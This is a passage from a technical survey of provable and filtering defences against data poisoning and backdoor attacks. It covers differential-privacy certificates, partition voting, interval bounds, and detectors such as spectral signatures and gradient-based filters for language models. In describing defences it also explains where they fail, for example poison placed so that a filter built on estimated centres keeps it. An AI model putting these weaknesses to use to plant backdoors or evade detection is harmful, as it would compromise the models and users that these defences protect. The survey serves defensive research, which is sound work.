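kε and δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

This weaker guarantee is called group privacy. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2022) uses it to certify predictions when several users of a federated system are malicious. Both ε and δ get worse as the group grows, and δ grows exponentially. A run with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 has an ε of 5 and a δ of about 0.002 for groups of 10, and an ε of 10 and a δ of about 0.34 for groups of 20.

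This rule is too pessimistic for DP-SGD because it uses only the final ε and δ and ignores how training works. Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* that a large part of a group rarely lands in the same batch. If q is 0.01 and an attacker plants 10 examples, about 90% of batches contain none of them and only 0.4% contain more than one. Schuchardt and colleagues analysed the sampling and the group together and obtained stronger guarantees than the general rule gives.

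*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) derives a guarantee for k added or removed examples. The number of these examples in a batch follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. In the worst case, their gradients all point in the same direction, so j of them shift the batch's sum by jC. The method computes how much the noise distributions with and without this random shift overlap, then combines the results over all steps. The resulting bound is exact for an observer who sees the weights after every step, but an attacker who cares only about the finished model may be able to achieve less than it allows.

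The older rule also causes numerical problems. To get a reasonable δ for a large group, the software must first compute ε for a single example at an extremely small δ, where rounding errors dominate. Ganesh tried a standard library on a run of 2,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and δ = 0.000001. For groups of nine or more, the library returned an ε of infinity, although the run had a finite guarantee that Ganesh's method could compute.

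### Certifying single predictions

Ma and colleagues' theorem is usually applied to an overall figure such as expected accuracy. A limit on that figure does little for someone who depends on the prediction for one input, because an attacker might target that input while leaving the average almost unchanged. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) uses DP to certify individual predictions against poisoning. Its certificates guarantee that the prediction for a given input stays the same if an attacker adds, deletes or modifies up to a stated number of training examples, called the certified radius.

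*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena et al., 2026) later gave a tighter guarantee for this approach. The developer runs DP-SGD many times on the same data, with fresh random numbers each time, and uses every resulting model to classify the input. The official answer is the one that training produces most often. Let p₁ be a lower limit on the probability of that answer and p₂ an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up, both estimated from the models' votes. Poisoning changes the official answer only if it makes the runner-up at least as likely as that answer.

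DP limits how far these probabilities can move. Rearranging the definition shows that a probability p cannot fall below e^(−ε) × (p − δ). A DP-SGD run has no single ε and δ, however. For each ε there is a smallest δ for which the guarantee holds, and these pairs form a curve, δ(ε), called the privacy profile. Each pair gives a valid lower limit, and Saxena and colleagues take the best one on the curve. For a given kind of change to the data, the prediction is certified if

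max over ε of e^(−ε) × (p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) × (1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

The first term is the lowest probability the leading answer can have. The second is the lowest probability of getting an answer other than the runner-up, so 1 minus this term is the highest probability the runner-up can have. The condition holds exactly when the leading answer's lowest probability is greater than the runner-up's highest probability.

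Saxena and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, using batches of 128 on average, a cap of 1, a σ of 3, and 8 passes through the data. They note that in this range DP-SGD behaves much like a simpler procedure that adds normal noise without sampling. By that approximation, an answer that 90% of runs produce is safe against roughly 25 added or removed examples, and one that 99% of runs produce is safe against nearly 50. For the 99% answer, using only the pair with δ = 0.00001 and the general rule for groups would certify about half as many changes.

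The developer can only estimate the vote shares, so the number of models matters too. If 100 models all agree, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that at least 93% of runs would give that answer, which corresponds to a radius of about 30 in the same approximation. With 1,000 unanimous models, that lower bound rises to 99.3% and the radius to about 50. Saxena and colleagues list having to train many models as a limitation of their method, although the models can be trained in parallel.

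They also treat additions and removals separately. An attacker who makes R changes can add anywhere from 0 to R examples and remove the rest, which gives R + 1 cases. Adding and removing examples affect the two probability distributions differently, so each case has its own privacy profile. A single profile covering every case would have to combine the worst parts of all of them, which no real attack does. Checking each case separately gives larger certificates but requires 101 checks for R = 100.

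Saxena and colleagues found an error in an earlier proof by Liu and colleagues. In analyzing groups of changed examples, Liu and colleagues assumed that the sum of clipped gradients moves by at most C, however many examples the attacker changes. This bound is right for one example, but if r changed examples land in the same batch, the sum can move by rC, so the same noise hides the change less well.

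Saxena and colleagues corrected the formula by replacing σ with σ/r and the sampling probability q with 1 − (1 − q)^r, the chance that a batch contains at least one of the r changed examples. For their CIFAR-10 settings and 10 changed examples, σ drops from 3 to 0.3. The correction is cautious because it treats a batch with one changed example as if it contained all ten. Using the full privacy profile avoids this. Liu and colleagues had reported certificates more than twice as large as those of earlier methods, including voting ensembles, but their calculation relied on the faulty step, so the comparison is now unproven.

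A backdoor attacker also changes the test input by inserting the trigger, and a certificate for a photograph without the trigger doesn't automatically cover the same photograph with it. Saxena and colleagues extend their method by also adding noise to the test image and combining the two privacy profiles, so that one certificate covers changes to both the training data and the input. The certificate covers only small changes to the image, measured by the total difference in pixel values, so it would not cover a conspicuous patch. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set separate limits on the number of corrupted examples, the change to each one's content and label, and the change to the test input. They randomise the data instead of the gradients, and they assume the attacker can replace examples but not insert or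 delete them.

### Conditions on the guarantee

All of these results compare training on the poisoned data with training on the same data before the attack. They do not show that training on the clean data produces a good model. For example, a program that ignores its data and always outputs the same useless model satisfies the definition with ε and δ both zero, and no attacker can influence it. Similarly, if half of all training runs on clean data would produce a model that misreads a certain road sign, DP ensures only that a few corrupted examples cannot change that fraction much.

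The comparison also covers only the data used in the noisy training. Saxena and colleagues started from a network that others had already trained on ImageNet without noise. Their certificates count only changes to the CIFAR-10 images, so they give no guarantee against an attacker who had poisoned ImageNet.

The guarantee limits the probability that training produces a bad model. A developer who trains and releases one model may know that the probability of a working backdoor is at most 1%, but cannot tell from the proof whether that model has one. Trying several settings and keeping the best model weakens the guarantee, because each trial uses the data again. Abadi and colleagues point out that the privacy accounting has to include those trials, although there are ways to do so that give a smaller total than adding up the full privacy loss of each trial.

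The noise must also stay secret until the attacker has finished choosing the poison. Ma and colleagues' proof assumes that the attacker knows everything except the random numbers. An attacker who could predict them, for instance from a reused seed, could design examples for that exact training run. An insider who controls the random numbers could choose ones that favour a particular model. In either case, the probabilities in the definition would no longer describe the attacker's chances.

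The guarantee holds only if the code exactly follows the procedure in the proof. Many image classifiers, for example, use batch normalisation, which rescales each example's internal values using averages over the whole batch. A corrupted example can then alter the gradients of the others, and capping its own gradient doesn't limit that influence. Saxena and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the averages at their values from earlier training.

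Developers more commonly depart from the proofs in how they form batches. The usual proofs assume that each example enters each batch independently, as in step 1 above. Most training programs shuffle the data and cut it into batches, which is faster and uses every example exactly once per pass. With independent sampling, an example misses about 37% of passes and may appear more than once in others, and the proof relies on that uncertainty. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they shuffled in practice and assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues later proved that the guarantee for shuffled batches can be substantially weaker, including over many passes. Developers who shuffle but report the ε for independent sampling may therefore overstate their protection.

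## Guarantees from split training sets and from computed limits on the weights

A developer can prove resistance to poisoning without relying on noise in two ways. One is to have several models decide each answer and keep each training example out of most of their training sets. The other is to compute limits on the weights that an allowed attack could produce. Both approaches can give certificates that hold with certainty, even if the attacker knows the random seed.

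### One example, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into N parts, trains a separate model on each part and has the models vote on every input. Adding or deleting an example changes only one part, so it changes at most one model and one vote per input.

Suppose there are 100 models. For a certain photograph, 60 vote for "cat", 25 for "dog" and the other 15 for various other classes. The attacker does best by turning votes for "cat" into votes for "dog", because each one narrows the gap by two. After 17 changes "cat" still leads by 43 to 42, and an 18th could put "dog" ahead. The certified radius is therefore 17. If the leading class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂,

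radius = ⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, n₂ counts as one vote higher.

A hash function, a fixed rule for turning data into a number, assigns each example to a part using only that example's content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by N and use the remainder. If the program instead assigned examples to the parts in rotation, one insertion near the start would move every later example to a different part and could change every vote.

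Altering an image can change its pixel sum, which can move it from one part of the training set to another. Because this changes both parts, one substitution can flip two votes. A radius of 17 insertions or deletions therefore covers only eight substitutions.

The proof also requires the unaffected models to come out exactly as before. Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model. The training code they had borrowed rescaled images using averages over the whole training set, so one example could have slightly altered every model's input. They calculated separate averages for each part instead.

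The certificate is useful even if the developer has only the poisoned data. If the 60–25 vote came from a training set with 17 inserted examples, removing them to recover the clean data could not change the answer. This also holds for an input that contains a trigger, provided that the models voted on that input. The certificate doesn't rule out a trigger that would mislead cleanly trained models too, and a large gap on a photograph without the trigger doesn't guarantee a large gap once the trigger is added.

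The developer can also choose what counts as one change. If the developer hashes each document by its website's name, all of that site's pages go to the same model, and an attacker who controls the site can flip only one vote no matter how many pages they poison. An attacker with many websites could still flip many votes.

### More voters, less data for each

With N models, the radius cannot exceed N/2, so certifying a large radius requires many models. But adding models leaves fewer training examples for each one. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

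| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood for half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
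| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting can produce accurate predictions even when the individual models are weak. On MNIST, 3,000 models that were each wrong about half the time reached 93.4% accuracy by voting, because their mistakes were spread over many classes. On harder tasks, the individual models become too weak for voting to compensate. For example, splitting the traffic sign training set among 100 models leaves each with only about nine images per class.

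The 509 changes on MNIST amount to 0.85% of the training set, but the nine on CIFAR-10 are only 0.018%. These figures hold even if the attacker could choose a different set of poisoned examples for every test image, which no real attacker could do in one training run.

Much larger certificates are possible if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn features from all the images, without labels, and use labels only from its own part. Levine and Feizi's 1,000-model version for CIFAR-10 classified 89.0% of test images correctly, and for half of the test images its predictions were guaranteed to withstand 392 changed labels. The certificates don't cover altered or inserted images, which would affect the features that all the models share.

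Training the models takes fairly little compute, because each example is used in only one of them. Based on the times Levine and Feizi report, training the 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor. Classifying an input takes more compute than it would with a single model, because the input has to go through all 50.

### Random samples and overlapping parts

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves a similar guarantee for bagging, an older method that trains each model on a random sample of the data. If an attacker alters r of n examples, a sample of s examples drawn with replacement contains none of the altered ones with probability (1 − r/n)^s. For 100 altered examples out of 60,000 and samples of 100, this probability is about 85%.

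In the worst case, all the remaining 15% of models switch from the leading answer to the runner-up, so the leading answer is safe if its lead is more than about 31 percentage points. With 1,000 models, Jia and colleagues certified correct answers for 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 changed examples. They report that the DP method of Ma and colleagues certified none at that attack size, even on the easier task of telling 1s from 7s. They also prove that no method can certify a larger radius without assuming something about how the individual models learn.

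Bagging counts an altered example as one change, since the alteration doesn't affect which positions in the dataset the samples draw from. When models are trained on separate parts of the data, an altered example can count as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, which complicates comparisons with bagging. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) later reported that 1,200 separate MNIST models had a certified accuracy of 92.1% for 100 insertions or deletions, slightly above bagging's figure. But 100 substitutions can count as 200 changes, for which the separate models' certified accuracy was 86.5%, well below bagging's.

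Bagging's certificates also have a small chance of being wrong, because the developer estimates the vote shares from a limited number of models. Wang and colleagues point out that a 0.1% error rate applies to a test set of fixed size, but a deployed system keeps receiving new inputs, so the chance of at least one false certificate keeps rising. Splitting the training set into separate parts avoids this problem.

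Wang and colleagues' own method, finite aggregation, keeps the fixed assignment but lets the parts overlap. It splits the data into N × d small buckets instead of N parts, then trains N × d models on d buckets each. Each model still trains on about 1/N of the data, and each example is now used to train d models, which is still 1/N of the total.

With separate parts, the proof must allow for every poisoned example reaching a model that had voted "cat", so in the 60–25 vote each one could narrow the gap by two votes. Overlap helps because each example reaches 32 models, and corrupting those that had already voted "dog" can't narrow the gap. If every bucket's models voted in the same proportions as the whole, each poisoned example would narrow the gap by the equivalent of only 1 + 0.60 − 0.25 = 1.35 votes, and the radius would rise from 17 to 25. The attacker can target buckets whose models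 mostly voted "cat", so the true radius lies somewhere between those figures.

The table gives Wang and colleagues' certified accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Insertions or deletions | 50 separate models | 1,600 overlapping models, each on 1/50 of the data | 250 separate models | 4,000 overlapping models, each on 1/250 of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% | 44.3% | 46.5% |
| 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 34.0% | 37.6% |

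The gains are modest for 16 or 32 times as much training. Training all 1,600 models would take about 40 hours on one processor, based on the time Levine and Feizi give for such models. The number of parts the data is split into matters more. Fifty parts work better against 10 changes and 250 work much better against 20, so the developer has to decide in advance what size of attack to prepare for.

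### Using the votes better

The 15 models that voted for neither "cat" nor "dog" don't affect the outcome, but each also scores every class. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses those scores. The first round picks the two classes with the most votes, and in the second round every model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher. If 11 of the 15 scored "cat" higher, the result becomes 71 to 29, and an attacker has to flip at least 21 votes in that round even to force a tie. But if most of the 15 scored "dog" higher, the gap shrinks and so does the certificate.

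A run-off also gives the attacker more ways to win. They can turn enough votes to "dog" in the second round, or push "cat" into third place in the first. They can also take enough first-round votes from "dog" that "cat" instead faces an opponent that is easier to help. Rezaei and colleagues calculate the size of the smallest attack that could succeed in each round and use the smaller number as the radius.

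Adding the run-off to finite aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on the traffic signs. In some cases a run-off among separate models beat finite aggregation while using about 1/32 as much training. Rezaei and colleagues also report gains of up to 27 points over the previous best, but most of that came from using more computation to get better individual models. With those models, the run-off added at most 3.7 points.

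Certifying each prediction separately can also make a guarantee weaker than necessary, because ten poisoned examples might be able to change any one of a thousand predictions but only a few of them at the same time. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates the largest number of predictions that one attack can change together. This number matters if an attacker wants to cause general damage, but protecting one particular input still requires an individual certificate. Wang and colleagues compared individual and collective guarantees for a single changed example and 50 CIFAR-10 models. Individual certificates covered 67.9% of test images, and the accuracy guaranteed over the whole test set was 68.8%, compared with 70.2% with no attack.

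### Following an attack through training

All of these methods replace one model with many. Certifying a single model is harder because it requires accounting for every possible poisoned dataset at once. An attacker can choose 10 examples out of 60,000 in more than 10⁴¹ ways, and can then change the chosen examples in many different ways.

The exact answer is hard to find even for very simple models. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) asked how many training labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier fits the new labels and gives the attacker's answer on a chosen input. They proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. The number can be very small. In a set of thousands of handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough to let a classifier read a particular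 0 as a 4.

A limit that is safe but too cautious is easier to calculate. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does this by tracking the weights instead of the datasets. In the simplest version, the program stores an interval for each weight rather than a single number. At every training step, it calculates the lowest and highest values each weight could have after any allowed attack. The final intervals form a box that contains every model the attacker could have produced. If every model in the box gives the same answer to an input, that answer has a certificate.

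In a small example, a model has one weight, w, which starts at 1, and four training examples with target values 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. The loss on each example is half the squared difference between w and the target, so the gradient is w minus the target. The learning rate is 0.1, every step uses all four examples, and the attacker may replace one of them with anything. The program clips each gradient to a length of 1, because a replacement's gradient could otherwise have any length, which would make the interval infinite.

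At the first step the clean gradients are −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8, which would raise w to 1.05. The attacker can limit the rise to 1.005 by replacing the last example with one whose gradient is +1, or increase it to 1.07 by replacing the first example with one whose gradient is −1. The interval after one step is therefore 1.005 to 1.07, exactly the range the attacker can reach.

From the second step on, the program starts from an interval of possible weights. To find the lowest possible new weight, it takes the lowest old weight and subtracts the learning rate times the highest possible average gradient. In this model, a high gradient only occurs when the weight is high, so no real training run combines the lowest weight with the highest gradient. The program includes that combination anyway because it does not track how the weight and the gradient depend on each other.

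| Steps | Weights the attacker can really reach | Interval the program calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 to 1.070 | 1.005 to 1.070 |
| 2 | 1.010 to 1.135 | 1.005 to 1.140 |
| 10 | 1.04 to 1.51 | 0.81 to 1.73 |

With more steps, the range the attacker can reach never gets wider than 0.87, because the clean examples keep pulling the weight back, but the calculated interval keeps widening until it is useless. If the model answers "yes" whenever w is above 0.9, no attack can change its answer after ten steps, but the interval includes 0.81, so the answer gets no certificate. Such a method is sound, because it never certifies an answer that an attack could change, but incomplete, because it fails to certify some safe answers.

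In a neural network, the excess also builds up from layer to layer because the program multiplies intervals for the weights by intervals for the values from the layer below. Sosnin and colleagues reduce it by replacing the interval arithmetic with optimisation methods that track some of the dependencies but require more computation.

Their approach needs only one model, and the same box of weight limits applies to every input. It can also certify that deleting a person's data would leave a prediction unchanged, and it can help provide DP guarantees for a model's answers. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining it with voting. Computing a box for each voting model could show that some poisoned examples would not change even the one vote they can affect.

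### The exact worst case

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) calculate the most damage an attacker can do, without overestimating it. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem and use a solver to find the most damaging attack. If the solver finishes, it also proves that no other attack does more damage.

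Each example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes that example and 0 otherwise, and these variables add up to at most the attacker's budget. A ReLU, a common type of network unit, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so the problem also needs an on-off variable for each combination of unit, example and step. A network with 100 such units, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100 examples, would need ten million of these variables. The weights are also unknown after the first step, so the problem contains products of unknown quantities, which are difficult for solvers.

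Exact certificates are therefore feasible only for small linear models so far. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues present the method mainly as a research tool for finding out what the best attacks look like and where methods that need less computation lose precision.

These certificates, like those from Abstract Gradient Training, apply to one random seed and one order of the data. They hold even if the attacker knows both. The proof assumes that each poisoned example replaces the original in the same batches, so it doesn't cover an attack that also reshuffles the data. Retraining with a new seed requires a new certificate.

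### Attackers who also change the input

Most of these methods count changed examples and ignore how large each change is. Changing one pixel in an image counts as much toward the certified radius as replacing the whole image. They also don't account for changes to the test input, although a backdoor attacker adds a trigger to it.

Rose and Oprea's framework sets a separate limit on each kind of change, so it certifies a region of attacks instead of a single radius. For example, a prediction might be safe against many slightly altered training examples or a few heavily altered ones. If the attacker could also alter the input, the prediction would be safe only against fewer or smaller changes to the training examples.

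The developer repeatedly draws a random sample of the training data, adds noise to its contents and labels, trains a model on it and tests the model on a noisy copy of the test input. The certified answer is the one these models give most often. To certify it, Rose and Oprea calculate how far an allowed attack can move the probability distribution of the noisy data. They measure the distance with f-divergences, which average a function of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. One of these, the hockey-stick divergence, also underlies the privacy profiles in DP certificates.

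There are usually too many possible samples for an exact calculation, so Rose and Oprea group them by how much corruption they contain. If 10 of 50,000 examples are corrupted, about 98% of samples of 100 contain none of them, and in those samples only the change to the test input matters. For samples that contain corrupted examples, the noise limits the divergence. The average of these limits, weighted by how common each group is, gives a limit for the whole procedure. The formula works with any kind of noise that has a known limit, so a new type of attack doesn't require a new proof from scratch. Several earlier certificates, including bagging's, are special cases.

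### DP-SGD compared with voting

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* compares the two main ways of certifying individual predictions, DP-SGD and voting among separate models. Saxena and colleagues plotted certified accuracy against the number of changed examples for both, using 100 voting models on CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 or 200 on MNIST. All the models were ResNet18 image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. The paper reports an improvement over earlier calculations for DP-SGD but does not conclude that either method is better.

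A calculation from their CIFAR-10 settings suggests why neither would be better in every case. The table assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining votes and uses the same approximation for DP-SGD as the previous section.

| Share of models giving the leading answer | Radius with 100 voters | Approximate radius with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 25 |
| 99% | 49 | 50 |
| 99.9% | Not possible with 100 voters | 65 |

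When the majority is moderate, voting certifies more changes than DP-SGD, but 100 voters can never certify more than 50. DP-SGD has no such limit, although proving a 99.9% share with 99.9% confidence takes about 6,900 models that all give the same prediction. The shares will also differ between the methods, because each voter trains on only 500 images, while each DP-SGD model trains on all 50,000 through noisy gradients.

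Voting needs much less computation than certification with DP-SGD. Each voter went through its 500 images up to 400 times, so 100 voters processed at most 20 million images. A single DP-SGD model also processed 20 million, making 8 passes through 50,000 images with 50 altered copies of each. Training one DP-SGD model therefore took about as much work as training all 100 voters, and a certificate needs hundreds or thousands of such models.

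The voting certificates, like those for DP-SGD, don't cover poison in ImageNet, where a single image could have influenced all 100 voters.

Saxena and colleagues also extended voting to triggers by adding noise to the test input. If an attacker has corrupted R of N parts, a voter picked at random is corrupted with probability R/N, and otherwise only the change to the input matters. With δ_b(ε) for the privacy profile of the noise on the input, the profile of the whole procedure is

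δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) × δ_b(ε)

Their proof assumes each changed example affects only one part. This holds for insertions and deletions, but a substitution can affect two parts when the hash depends on the example's content, as in Levine and Feizi's method. The certificates for substitutions would then have to be about half as large.

### From class labels to text

Nearly all of these results are for classifiers that choose from a short list of answers. Saxena and colleagues cite one method for language tasks, CROWD (2024), and it too certifies classifiers. A chatbot can answer the same question in many acceptable ways, so a hundred models would rarely write the same paragraph.

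The models could vote on one token at a time, but good models often disagree about wording. If 40 prefer "large" and 38 prefer "big", the radius is at most 1, even though either word would do. A certificate for a 200-token answer would be only as strong as the closest of its 200 votes. Grouping answers by meaning would widen the gaps, but the certificate would then depend on the program that groups the answers.

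Splitting the data is another obstacle, because with 100 voters, each would learn from 1% of the pretraining text. A developer could instead start all of them from one pretrained model and split only the later training data, but the certificate would not cover poison in the pretraining text. Calculated intervals avoid the split, but they tend to widen with every step, and pretraining the OPEN-1B language model took about 81,000 steps.

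Voting fits some parts of a language model's training better than others. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same question and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict these choices. Choosing between two answers is a vote with two options, so a group of reward models trained on separate parts of the data could certify individual comparisons. But the language model learns from many thousands of these comparisons, including close votes with no certificate, and certifying comparisons one by one does not limit their combined effect on it.

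## The case for inspecting examples and removing the bad ones

A corrupted example that a developer finds and deletes before training has no effect on the model. Clipping, noise and voting leave such examples in the training data and limit their influence, but later training steps can amplify the influence that remains. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls filtering the most effective defence against poisoned datasets for this reason.

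An accurate filter keeps nearly all the clean examples, and they retain their full influence because the developer trains one ordinary model on them without capping each example's effect, adding noise or splitting the data.

Inspection can also work against attacks too large for most of the guarantees described so far. Suppose an attacker corrupts 500 of 5,000 examples. A vote among 100 models can certify a prediction against at most 50 changed examples, and a DP guarantee with ε = 0.1 may permit a 90% attack success rate once the attacker controls 69 examples. But 500 similar examples can be easier to detect than five, because they form a pattern.

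### Removing outliers

The oldest kind of filter deletes examples that lie far from the rest. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates how much general damage an attacker can still do after such a filter. The filter combines two rules for data with two classes. The sphere rule deletes any example too far from the average, or centre, of its class. The slab rule does the same but measures distance only along the line through the two centres. The attacker knows both rules and can add up to αn poisoned examples to a clean set of n.

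Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean examples and the surviving poisoned ones, so no other model has a lower total. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean examples alone cannot exceed that total. For any comparison model θ, therefore,

clean loss of the trained model ≤ clean loss of θ + α × (largest loss of θ on any example the filter lets through)

Suppose some model parameters θ have an average clean loss of 0.03, and no example that passes the filter has a loss above 0.2 under θ. An attacker who adds 30% poison then cannot raise the trained model's clean loss above 0.09. The filter is useful even when it misses poison, because it limits how extreme the surviving poison can be.

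Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres. They certified that, with 30% poison, the error would be at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and at most 10% for telling dogs from fish. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%. Film reviews were much harder to protect. Adding only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, because the reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review was favourable, which gave the attacker many ways to create poison that the filter would accept.

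A real developer has to estimate the centres from data that include the poison. Suppose clean values average 0 and the filter deletes anything more than 3 from the average. If the attacker adds 30 points at 3.9 for every 100 clean ones, the average moves to 0.9. The poisoned points are then exactly 3 away, so the filter keeps them all. With estimated centres, 30% poison raised the error on 1s and 7s from 1% to 40%, although the certificate still held for up to about 5% poison.

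The certificate assumes that the filter deletes few important clean examples and that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data. It also needs a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. Calculating it requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing filter designs, not for guaranteeing a deployed system.

### Searching inside the network

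Images with a backdoor trigger are rarely distinguishable from other images by their pixels. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for them using a network trained on the suspect data. For each image, they recorded its representation, the numbers that a late layer of the network produces. Within each class, they found the direction in which the representations vary most and scored every image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. They deleted the highest-scoring images and trained again from scratch. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, but it works on representations because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so training amplifies it.

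The researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In the main experiments, attack success rates started between 74% and 99.9%, and filtering reduced them to within a percentage point of the rate for a cleanly trained network. The developer has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the program deletes 1.5 times that many from every class. With a limit of 250, it deletes 3,750 images from the ten classes, at least 3,500 of them clean, but accuracy hardly changed in the experiments.

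Tran and colleagues also proved that the method works if

(distance between the clean and poisoned averages)² ≥ 6σ²/α

where σ² limits how much either group varies in any direction and α is now the poisoned share of the class. If σ is 1, the averages must be about 7.7 apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, 24 apart at 1% and 245 apart at 0.01%. The method may work at smaller distances, but the proof covers rare poison only if it stands out a great deal.

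Another approach sorts the network's representations of each class's examples into two clusters. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used it on stop signs that had a sticker on them and were labelled "speed limit". The network still detects features of a stop sign in these images, so their representations fall into a different cluster from those of the real speed limit signs.

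The recall of such a detector is the share of poisoned examples that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Chen and colleagues reached an F1 of nearly 100% on handwritten digits, even with a third of the data poisoned, and 100% on traffic signs and film reviews.

The clustering program always produces two clusters, even from clean data. To find out whether one was poisoned, Chen and colleagues trained a new model without it and had that model label the excluded examples. They treated the cluster as poisoned if the model gave more of its examples some other label than their original one. The model correctly labeled at least 90% of the examples in the poisoned digit clusters. It correctly labeled only 45% of the stickered stop signs, but that was still enough to expose the cluster. A developer can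 then correct the labels and resume training, which removed a backdoor from a digit classifier in 14 passes, compared with 80 for retraining from scratch. In the film reviews, a summary of the smaller cluster's vocabulary revealed the trigger, the signature "travelerthehorse". Bounding doesn't give a developer this kind of information about an attack.

### From classes to gradients

A language model that writes free text has no short list of classes to sort examples by, so Wu and colleagues' method, GraCeFul, sorts them by their gradients. It uses only the gradient at the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GraCeFul applies a mathematical transform also used in image compression, keeps the 1/64 of the result that describes the broadest patterns, and reduces that to 32 numbers per example. It then groups the examples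 into two clusters and deletes the smaller one.

Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on Llama-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, using four question-answering datasets with 10% of the examples poisoned. The attack success rate fell to 0% in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack, and accuracy stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the undefended model's. Filtering one dataset took 40 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for ordinary training.

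The main weakness of CUBE, an older method that clusters a model's internal states, was false alarms. It caught every poisoned example but deleted so many clean ones that accuracy on the WebQA dataset fell from about 47% to 38%. GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples in WebQA, but the backdoor still didn't work. An imperfect filter can therefore be enough if it leaves too few poisoned examples for the attack to succeed.

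### How GradSentry scores an example

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces clustering with a score that depends only on one example's gradient. Llama-2-7B's output layer is a matrix with 32,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and 4,096 columns. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to this matrix and keeps the first eighth of the rows and of the columns, a block of 4,000 by 512.

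For a sequence of T tokens, the full gradient is

G = (p₁ − y₁)h₁ᵀ + … + (p_T − y_T)h_Tᵀ

Here h_t is the model's internal state just before token t, and p_t lists the probabilities the model gives each possible token. The list y_t has a 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 everywhere else. Each term is a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same vector.

The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. GradSentry computes the 16 largest singular values of the block and divides each by their sum, which gives shares q₁ to q₁₆. The score is their entropy, a measure of how evenly the total is spread:

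H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + … + q₁₆ ln q₁₆) / ln 16

H is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 contribute equally. Four equal directions give 0.5 and eight give 0.75. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples have a higher H than clean ones. They suggest that the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's text from a poisoned example, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

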